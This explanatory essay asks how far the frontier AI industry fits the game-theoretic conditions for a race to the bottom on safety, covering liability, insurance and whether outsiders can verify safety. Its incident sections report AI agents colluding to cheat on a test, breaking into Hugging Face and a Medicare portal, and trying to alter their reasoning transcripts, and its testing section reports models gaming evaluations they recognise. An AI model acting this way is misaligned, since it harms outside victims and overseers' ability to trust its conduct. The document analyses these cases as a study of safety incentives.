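# How closely the frontier AI industry matches the conditions for a race to the bottom

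## What is a race to the bottom, and what conditions produce one?

A race to the bottom is a competition in which each rival lowers a standard under pressure from the others, until all of them are worse off than if all had kept it. The idea comes from American corporate law, where states competed to attract incorporations by loosening their rules. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in a 1933 Supreme Court case, described this as a race of laxity. Economists later applied the idea to taxes, labor law and pollution. Researchers now apply it to AI companies, where the standard at risk is safety: how long a company tests a model before release, how well it guards the model against misuse, and whether it will hold back a dangerous one.

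Suppose two companies are about to release similar AI models, and each has planned three months of safety tests. If both run the tests, they split the market and each gains 3 points. If only one skips them, it gets to market early and gains 4, while the other gains 0. If both skip them, they still split the market, but their untested products lead to accidents and lawsuits, so each gains 1.

The first company earns more by skipping testing whatever the second does: 4 instead of 3 if its rival tests, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival skips. The same is true for the second company, so both skip, and each earns 1 when it could have earned 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither cut them. Both companies skipping is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in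 which no player can gain by changing only its own. Good intentions at one company don't fix the problem, because a company that alone goes back to testing drops from 1 to 0.

Ordinary competition can look much like a race to the bottom to the companies in it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a price war also leaves every seller worse off than if all had kept their prices up, yet customers mostly benefit, and antitrust law exists partly to stop sellers from agreeing to end it. A company that finds a cheaper way to train a model and passes on the saving hasn't made anyone less safe. Competition becomes harmful when companies cut protections for people who have no say in the transaction. To count as racing, a company must also make the cut because of its rivals. A company that drops a test because it never caught anything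 isn't racing, and neither is one that would have dropped the test without any rivals.

Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier in late November 2026 as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Other American developers include xAI and Meta, and China has dozens, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance. OpenAI's own charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warns of late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

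### A model of the race

A model of two companies with two choices each is very simple. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows any number of teams and any degree of caution, and later authors still extend its model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote the paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute nine years before ChatGPT, and they had in mind a single race to build the first very powerful AI.

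In this model, n teams compete to build the AI first. Each has a capability c, which stands for talent, money and equipment and is drawn at random from 0 to μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

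A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, as does every other team. The variable e is enmity, which measures how much worse off a rival's success leaves a team than its own would, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets e = 0.4 to mean that a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

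Since safety always runs from 0 to 1, μ measures how widely the teams differ in ability compared with the most that any of them can gain by abandoning precautions. When μ is large, talent and money mostly decide who wins, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is close to zero, the winner depends on who skimps most, and the only equilibrium is one in which no team takes any precautions.

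First consider the case where no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation at the time, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to develop. Since all the teams are in the same position, we can look for a single level of safety s that all of them choose and none wants to leave. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε.

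Shaving raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. The AI works with probability s whoever wins, so the expected payoff is s from winning and (1 − e)s from losing, a difference of se. The expected gain from shaving is therefore ε × se/μ.

The extra risk ε of wrecking the prize hurts the team only when it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The prize is worth 1, so the expected loss is ε/n.

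As long as se/μ is larger than 1/n, shaving pays, and every team keeps at it. They stop where the two are equal, at s = μ/(en), which leaves a risk of disaster of

1 − μ/(en).

If μ is at least as large as en, a team doesn't benefit from reducing its precautions, even if it starts from complete safety. Every team therefore takes full precautions, and the risk is zero.

Adding a team changes this formula by lowering the expected harm to each team from its own recklessness, not by making a small gain in speed more valuable. Each team becomes less likely to win, and a team that will probably lose has little to fear from its own recklessness because its precautions matter only if it comes first.

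Now let every team know every capability. The most capable team wins, and what counts is its lead over the second, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to Δ below the leader's, and so would win an AI that works with probability s − Δ. If it stays behind it gets (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is as careful as the leader can afford to be. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halve the enmity and its safety doubles. A lead as large as e allows full safety. Averaged over all the leads that chance might produce, the risk is

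1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e,

and when μ is e or more one adds (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ), which corrects for leads so long that the leader has no reason to skimp. Armstrong and colleagues also solve a middle case, in which each team knows its own capability and nobody else's. The table sets μ = 1 and works out the risk of disaster from their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
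|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody should read these percentages as forecasts. The choice of μ = 1 is arbitrary, and at μ = 2 the 50% in the top row becomes zero. The directions carry more weight: risk rises with enmity, falls with μ, and in most cases rises with the number of teams. (When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams lower the risk, because a weak team is then unlikely to win and only weak teams gamble.)

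The model fits the definition of a race to the bottom because the teams end up worse off than if they had all kept to full safety. With two teams, enmity of 1 and no information, each team has a half chance of winning, and the winner's AI has a half chance of working, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. Under full safety, each team would still have a half chance of winning, but the AI would be certain to work, so the expected payoff would be 0.5. With five teams, the expected payoff is 0.04, compared with 0.2 under full safety. The decline can be gradual. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team repeatedly trims its precautions a little in response to the others, until it reaches the equilibrium.

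### How far to trust it

Enmity (e) in this model measures only the gap between winning and losing, which can be wide because the rivals detest each other or simply because the winner takes all the money. Bova and colleagues use this to study a pledge by every company to give away part of any enormous future profit. If each company pledges half to causes it quite likes, rating that use of the money as 40% as bad as a disaster, their formula multiplies enmity by 0.625. The risk for two uninformed teams at e = 1 then drops from 50% to 20%, even though the companies are no friendlier to each other. Evidence about hostility and evidence about profits therefore both bear on e, and need to be examined separately.

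The result about information is shakier. The 2013 model assumes that the highest score always wins, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call a strong assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They model two states racing for a dangerous military technology, where luck affects who wins and a parameter sets how "decisive" a small lead is. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When a race is highly decisive, letting the rivals see each other's capabilities is riskier than leaving each to know only its own, but otherwise it is safer. This is because rivals who discover that they are close in capability cut safety drastically, while those who discover that they are far apart feel less pressure to cut it.

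The 2013 model also leaves out time, because each team chooses only once, whereas real companies watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms set their speed at every moment while knowledge of safety advances at a fixed rate. Danger begins when the leading firm's capability exceeds that knowledge. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels either racing or restraint can happen, and when the danger is high enough, restraint remains an equilibrium but flat-out racing does not. Even selfish firms can show restraint, because a disaster would end their own profits too. In their model, hidden capabilities also make restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. This conflicts with the 2013 finding that ignorance is safest. The 2026 model seems the better guide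 for companies that release several models a year, because it lets firms respond to each other over time.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices on their opponent's last move and their own place in the race, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Players in a stylized game aren't company boards, so this shows only that the mechanism doesn't depend on the perfectly calculating agents the theory assumes. The mechanism is no longer controversial among economists, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as familiar and focuses on its size.

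### Why other industries don't race to the bottom

In all these models, a cautious company loses something it never gets back. In most industries, it recovers much of that loss. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, list three ordinary sources of pressure to make products safe. Customers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them. Courts make companies pay for the harm they cause. Regulators fine unsafe companies or keep their products off the market. Drug companies would profit greatly from getting to market sooner, but they don't generally compete by dropping safety trials. Askell and colleagues' most plausible explanation is that markets, courts and regulators have together raised the "bottom" to a level most people accept.

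They give reasons to expect each pressure to be weaker in AI. Customers can reward safety only if they can see it, and they can't inspect a large neural network, just as airline passengers can't inspect the flight software. Even the developer may be unable to predict how its system will fail. Waiting to see which products cause accidents is a poor plan if the accidents might be irreversible.

Liability has different weaknesses. Many of the people an AI system harms will never have bought it, as when a biased tool for pre-trial decisions harms the accused rather than the court that uses it. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that it is hard to hold any one company responsible. And a very large disaster could cost more than the company or its insurer can pay, so the company has little financial reason to care how much worse an already ruinous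 accident gets.

In 2019, hardly any regulation was aimed at AI. Askell and colleagues thought good rules would be hard to write because regulators would need detailed technical knowledge and companies could move to another country. The US government has since leaned toward letting AI companies regulate themselves. After President Trump met technology leaders at the White House in late September 2026, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

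A sudden leap in progress would also weaken all three pressures at once. The company that made it might be years ahead of everyone else, and the prize would then be so large and arrive so fast that neither customers nor courts could react in time.

Askell and colleagues treat companies as if profit were their only motive, which they don't believe, because it gives something like a worst case. They also assume at least a moderate first-mover advantage, the extra reward for releasing or reaching a capability before rivals do. They concede that there may be none, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that coming later is often better. Their paper describes what happens if moving first is an advantage, but leaves open whether it is one in AI.

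Their account of what helps companies cooperate starts from the same kind of game as the two companies above. By "cooperate" they mean keeping up an acceptable level of care; the companies go on competing in everything else. Let p be the probability, in one company's estimation, that the other will be careful. Being careful is the better bet if

p × (both careful) + (1 − p) × (careful alone) > p × (careless alone) + (1 − p) × (both careless),

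where each bracket stands for what the company gains in that case. With the numbers used earlier the left side is 3p and the right side is 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. The right side is always larger, so no amount of trust makes testing worthwhile.

The result changes if courts begin to hold a company liable for skipping tests that its rival ran, but not for skipping tests that nobody ran, and the damages cut the gain from being careless alone from 4 to 2. The right side becomes 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so testing is the better choice whenever p is above one half. This one change turns the prisoner's dilemma into what theorists call an assurance game, in which each player does best by taking care if it is confident enough that the other will too.

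The five factors that Askell and colleagues identify are the five quantities in that inequality. Cooperation is more likely when

- each company is more confident that the other will be careful (high trust);
- both gain more from being careful together (shared upside);
- a company loses less by being the only careful one (low exposure);
- a company gains less by being the only careless one (low advantage);
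- both do worse if neither is careful (shared downside).

Close competition makes a race to the bottom more likely because a small cut in safety could change who leads, and each company knows that its rival is tempted to make one. Companies that compete repeatedly can reward care and retaliate against carelessness, so modeling their competition as a one-off game probably makes the outlook seem worse than it is. But a sudden leap in AI capability would leave no later round in which to retaliate.

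### Six conditions to check

Together, the two works suggest six conditions under which competition should push safety down. All six rest on an assumption in the models that precautions slow a company down or cost it money. Much safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, and companies will do that work anyway. The race threatens the precautions that protect people without helping the company win.

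Finding that a condition holds doesn't by itself tell us much about whether standards will fall. The condition might make little difference in models of a race to the bottom. Or it might matter a good deal in those models while actual standards stay the same because something else maintains them.

1. Harm falls on outsiders. Economists call such harm an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. The 2013 model leaves out everyone except the teams, and they race even though a disaster costs them everything; Askell and colleagues supply the outsiders, whose losses give a company still less reason for care. The industry matches if accidents and misuse mostly hurt people who are neither owners nor customers of the developer, and the developer seldom pays. Damages, fines or insurance premiums that rise with the harm would count against a match.

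2. Outsiders can't verify safety. This condition comes from the argument about customers and regulators, and it matters for trust between rivals as well, since a company can't reciprocate care that it can't see. It would be a match if buyers and officials had to rely mainly on what a developer says about its own model. Independent assessors with enough access to tell a safer model from a more dangerous one before release would count against, particularly if buyers or regulators then acted on the difference.

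3. Rewards go to whoever is first. In the 2013 model there is one prize and no second place. A close match would be a market in which releasing a model a few weeks early brings customers, researchers or computing power that rivals can't win back. If customers switch easily and followers catch up at low cost, the reward for speed is small and so is the temptation to skip tests.

4. There are several rivals, close together. Later models disagree about whether more rivals always means more danger, so the gap at the front deserves at least as much attention as the count. Several developers within a few months of one another would be a match. One developer far enough ahead to spend months on testing without losing its place would not, however many trailed behind it.

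5. The rivals are hostile. What matters is how bad each thinks it would be for the other to win, and the obvious place to look is between the United States and China, though companies in the same city can feel it too. Evidence for a match would be developers or governments that treat a rival's success as nearly as bad as a catastrophe, and that cite the rival as a reason to shorten safety work. Evidence against would be a preference for a rival's safe system over one's own unsafe one. OpenAI professed such a preference in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level general AI first.

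6. Margins are thin. Neither work lists this one by name. It follows from what Askell and colleagues call exposure: being the only careful company is far more dangerous for a firm that can't afford a bad quarter. The opposite is financial slack, money that a company can spend on safety or delay without endangering its survival or its place among rivals. A developer that would have trouble raising its next round of funding after a three-month delay matches the condition. Large reserves count against it, but only if the company could spend them on caution and keep its position, because cash in the bank doesn't bring back customers who have left for a faster competitor.

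## Who pays when a frontier developer cuts corners?

Suppose a safety test would delay a model's release and cost its developer $50 million. The test cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point, so it is worth $100 million to society, twice its price. But if the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the harm, the test saves it $10 million on average, so a company that cares only about profit would skip it.

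Such a company runs a test when

share of the harm it pays × reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm > cost of the test.

In this example, the developer would run the test only if it expected to pay for more than half of the harm. Competition makes the problem worse by raising the cost of delay. If a rival were about to release a similar model and waiting would cost the developer $90 million, the developer would run the test only if it expected to pay for more than 90% of the harm.

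A developer pays for an accident only if the victim finds out who caused the harm, decides to sue and wins, and even then the damages may not cover the whole loss. If victims get through each of these three steps half the time, and damages cover 80% of the loss, the developer would pay on average for 10% of the harm it does.

Bankruptcy limits the payment further. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay for the harm it causes. The table shows what the same one-point cut in risk is worth to a company with $20 billion in assets.

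| Size of the accident | Value of the cut to society | Value to a company liable for all the harm | Value to a company liable for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $200 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $200 million | $200 million |

Fear of lawsuits will never lead this company to spend more than $200 million on the precaution, however large the accident. The biggest frontier developers are worth far more than $20 billion, so the limit matters for them only in very large disasters. But much of their value depends on investors' confidence in future profits, which the disaster could destroy before any victim collected damages.

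### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company of about 200 people that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, but it could remove non-public information from the published account.

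To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, and accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat on the test. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They joined the attack even though they realized it was unethical and outside their task.

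OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. That matters for the theory because customers can punish a developer for a bad product, but this prototype had no customers.

People disagree about how careless OpenAI was. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* describes a dispute between Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who called the hack the first cyberattack by autonomous agents, and security researchers who saw a badly isolated test. The hack could be both a new problem for the whole field and one company's mistake. Delangue himself also thought that OpenAI had missed something basic. He told Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, that he didn't know why any frontier lab wouldn't monitor its agents' logs constantly.

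Hugging Face had to contain the breach and investigate it. Commercial AI tools blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. The company instead used a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) to review more than 17,000 actions. Delangue then asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and for $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defenses. As of late July, OpenAI had committed to neither.

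Delangue didn't threaten to sue. Novak (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* that he told CNN his company didn't necessarily have "the legal resources or the will" to go to court. He also said OpenAI had been a good partner before the attack, and a small company that depends on good relations across the industry is reluctant to sue.

OpenAI's carelessness did cost it something. It used 3 million hours of processor time to find out what its agents had done, and experts told Forlini that this time was worth between $4 million and $15 million. Some or all of that may have come out of the existing research budget, and an OpenAI engineer said the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. But the investigation compensated nobody. Its cost also can't be expressed as a share of the harm, because Delangue's $100 million was a request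 for future defenses, not an estimate of the damage.

### The Medicare breach

The second case started before the first but became public after it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and texts released to the Australian parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

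OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of past agent runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the breach. It wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public and said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The government caused part of the later delay. Its staff didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived.

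Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct damage minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Australian taxpayers paid to confirm the flaw and repair the portal, and for the taskforce and government review that followed. OpenAI apologized for the breach and for its slow response. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

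In both cases the victim relied on OpenAI to learn who was responsible. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it didn't know whose agents were involved until OpenAI came forward, five days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. Services Australia didn't know about its breach at all. Both cases show how an accident at a frontier developer can leave outsiders with costs that the developer doesn't repay, though neither shows that OpenAI dropped a precaution because of its rivals.

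### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Suppose the $10 billion accident instead harms the developer's own customers. Some of them sue, which again costs the developer a tenth of the harm, and others leave, taking $5 billion of future profit with them. The $50 million test is now worth running, because it saves the company $10 million in expected damages and $50 million in expected lost profit. Strangers can't put the same pressure on the developer because they have no subscription to cancel. How much real customers care about safety is a separate question, but they can at least act on whatever concern they have.

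Most of the lawsuits against AI companies also concern users. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI had settled claims against it, and courts had refused to apply Section 230 to chatbots. This American law protects websites from liability for what their users post, and it long shielded social media companies. Without that protection for chatbot companies, plaintiffs face one less obstacle, but they must still show that the chatbot caused the harm.

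The number of cases has since grown quickly. On June 1, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints in a single week of October. Many of the states' claims resemble those that Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three suits that same week in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

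These are allegations, and a filed complaint doesn't establish how much a developer will end up paying. But a company facing this many plaintiffs has a financial reason to make its chatbot safer for users. That pressure is still imperfect, because a child using a free chatbot isn't a paying customer, and a user who is becoming delusional may not want to stop using it.

A few lawsuits test whether a developer is also liable to people its users hurt. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers one by a woman who says the chatbot fed a man's delusions and helped him plan violence. According to her complaint, she reported him to OpenAI, which called her report extremely serious but didn't restrict his account. Police later arrested him, and he faced charges that included assault with a deadly weapon. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another,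 which alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a plan for murdering her husband. If such plaintiffs win, developers will have to take at least some harm to strangers into account. Unlike many other victims, these have a saved conversation that connects the harm to a particular company's product.

The attack on Hugging Face also led to a lawsuit, though Hugging Face isn't a party to it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. The group isn't asking for damages, but for a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter computer systems without permission.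 OpenAI says the case is without merit. Even if the group won completely, Hugging Face would receive no money, but OpenAI would risk penalties for defying a court if its agents broke into systems again.

The case depends partly on who is responsible for what an agent does. California's AB 316 bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. Anti-hacking laws generally require a knowing intrusion, and here the agents' recorded reasoning seems to contain more about the intrusion than the company knew. A court may have to decide whether that reasoning counts as the developer's knowledge.

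The industry matches the condition of external harm fairly closely for third parties. The match is looser for customers, who can leave and many of whom are already suing. One large award to a third party would loosen the match for third parties too, because every developer would have to expect similar awards.

### Insurers, investors and governments

Insurance could make a developer pay for carelessness before anything went wrong, if the insurer could tell careful developers from careless ones. If a policy covered the whole $10 billion accident, the fair premium would be $100 million lower for a developer that ran the test, so the developer would run it. This also depends on the courts, because liability insurance covers only what the policyholder would owe. If victims don't sue, the insurer has no reason to charge for the risk.

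Some insurers may prefer to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to ordinary business policies, so they mainly affect companies that use AI. A company whose policy has an exclusion must bear its own AI losses, which gives it a reason to ask the developer for a safer model or a promise to share the cost, but people outside the contract have no such bargaining power.

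Investors exert some pressure too. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Forlini expected its handling of the incident to affect the opening price. But investors value a company less because of what an accident will cost it, so if nobody makes OpenAI pay for harm to strangers, its share price needn't reflect that harm.

Governments have reacted more strongly. Members of Congress responded to the Hugging Face attack by proposing a "kill-switch" bill. Australia plans a dedicated AI regulator that could penalize developers for breaching safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents promptly, though the government hasn't yet said how large the penalties would be. Some American states already have fines of their own. The Australian review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offense for companies that don't take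 reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Prosecutors could use it even when no victim could afford to sue, which is where ordinary liability is weakest.

Political reaction follows publicity more than damage. The Medicare breach did little harm and still gave the government a reason to legislate in 2027, while a more harmful accident that nobody traced would not. A developer also bears only part of the political consequences of its own accidents. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the breach increased scrutiny of data center approvals, which every developer building in Australia needs. And if the consequences depend on what a company admits, it has less reason to look for problems in its old logs, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare breach. Penalties for late reporting help only if the regulator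 has another way to discover what happened.

### Wouldn't a catastrophe ruin the developer too?

A common reply is that a company has every reason to prevent the worst accidents, because causing one would destroy the company too. This is partly right, and it is why the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hold back.

But the company counts only its own loss. Imagine a disaster that would cost the world $50 trillion, including the whole value of a developer worth $500 billion. A precaution that lowers the chance of this disaster by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $50 billion to the world but only $500 million to the developer. The developer would take the precaution if it cost $400 million but not if it cost $2 billion, even though the benefit to the world would far exceed either cost. The people who run the company might also die in the disaster, and that could matter to them more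 than the share price. Even so, they would be weighing their own deaths against their own prize, much as the teams in the 2013 model do.

The reply also applies only to disasters that would ruin the developer. Forlini's security experts worried about agents getting into a bank or a hospital. Such an attack could hurt thousands of people without putting a large AI company out of business. What the company paid would then depend on whether the victims could trace the attack and sue.

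## Can outsiders tell how safe a model is?

Many buyers would pay more for a safer model if they could recognize one. Suppose 1,000 companies would each pay an extra $100,000 a year for an AI agent that stays out of systems it isn't authorized to use, and a developer could deliver one by running a $50 million test. Together, the companies would pay an extra $100 million a year. But if a rival can give the same assurance without running the test, and buyers can't tell the two products apart, they have no reason to pay extra for either one. The developer that ran the test then earns nothing from the $50 million it spent.

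Companies need to see how careful their rivals are for a different reason. In the prisoner's dilemma, both companies skip testing because each gains by skipping alone. If each can watch the other closely enough to match whatever it does, neither can skip alone for long. Their choice is then between both testing and both skipping, and both do better by testing. A promise of restraint works only if the other side can detect a breach in time to respond.

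### What published tests show

Most of what outsiders know about a new model comes from its system card, in which the developer describes the tests it ran and their results. These results are harder to interpret because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic measures this with tools that read a model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model took the situation for a test and let that affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but as cheema points out, it gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so readers can't correct the test results for this effect.

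OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six models they studied did worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is watching. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate a lot, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

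A quick experiment on a Claude model points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task it could complete honestly or by taking a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line explaining that the environment measured agents' behavior. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and covered one task, and its author calls it very tentative. The two results may be compatible, since the added line revealed what the test was about as well as that it was a test. If so, a published score can be too flattering or too harsh depending on what the model inferred the testers wanted, and outsiders can't tell which.

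Chinese models have this problem too. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models.

Outsiders can measure some aspects of a model's safety themselves, because anyone can try to break the safeguards of a public model. In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get each model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. A buyer or regulator could act on a difference that large. But the test came after release,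 and it covers only misuse by customers, so it can't reveal what a model might do on its own initiative.

### Models that only the developer uses

No customer could have tested the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never released it. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models inside the labs often haven't been through much safety testing and may run without safeguards. He thought, based on the year's incidents, that the published evaluations might not represent how the companies had used their models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) adds that both leading companies have acknowledged the gap. OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring used on its public versions when they hacked three companies.

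A developer can have a good reason to stop a model from refusing requests, because it can't otherwise find out how well the model can hack. But the safeguards a buyer sees on the public version then don't show how much risk there is inside the company.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that outside testers who see only the finished model arrive too late. Much of the danger also depends on procedures, such as whether a company's monitors cover every use of a model and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in wider access. But its point about timing is hard to dispute, because no test of a finished model could have caught an attack by a prototype.

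Outsiders also depend on the developer to learn what happened after an accident. In the Hugging Face case, Fortune reported on July 21 that the attackers were OpenAI's models, on July 29 that they had breached a second company, and on August 6 that agents had been passing notes to one another for months. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. Some of the delay may be because such events are hard to reconstruct, even for an honest developer. Chan described the AI tools that investigators used on the agents' records as "super, super unreliable", and his colleague Sam Manning said the agents had tried to cover their tracks and alter the transcripts of their reasoning.

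### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of developers. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3. It used 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers, and drew on public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven independent experts then graded the areas they knew best on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3), each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across areas. The table gives the overall result and two of the six areas.

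| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

Eight of the nine companies did better on sharing information than on assessing risk, and the ninth got the same grade for both. The gap between first and last is wide, but some of it may reflect differences in how much the companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't easily distinguish a company with poor practices from one that has good practices but says little about them. It also can't verify what companies tell it, and has to assume that official reports are true. That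 is a big assumption because, according to the same index, the reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match the companies' commercial conduct and their positions on legislation.

FAR.AI's results show that a bank choosing between companies by such grades can miss a difference that direct testing reveals. Google DeepMind scored only slightly below OpenAI in the index, with the same grades for risk assessment and information sharing. But an attacker could break the safeguards on Google's model for less than $300, while those on OpenAI's model held.

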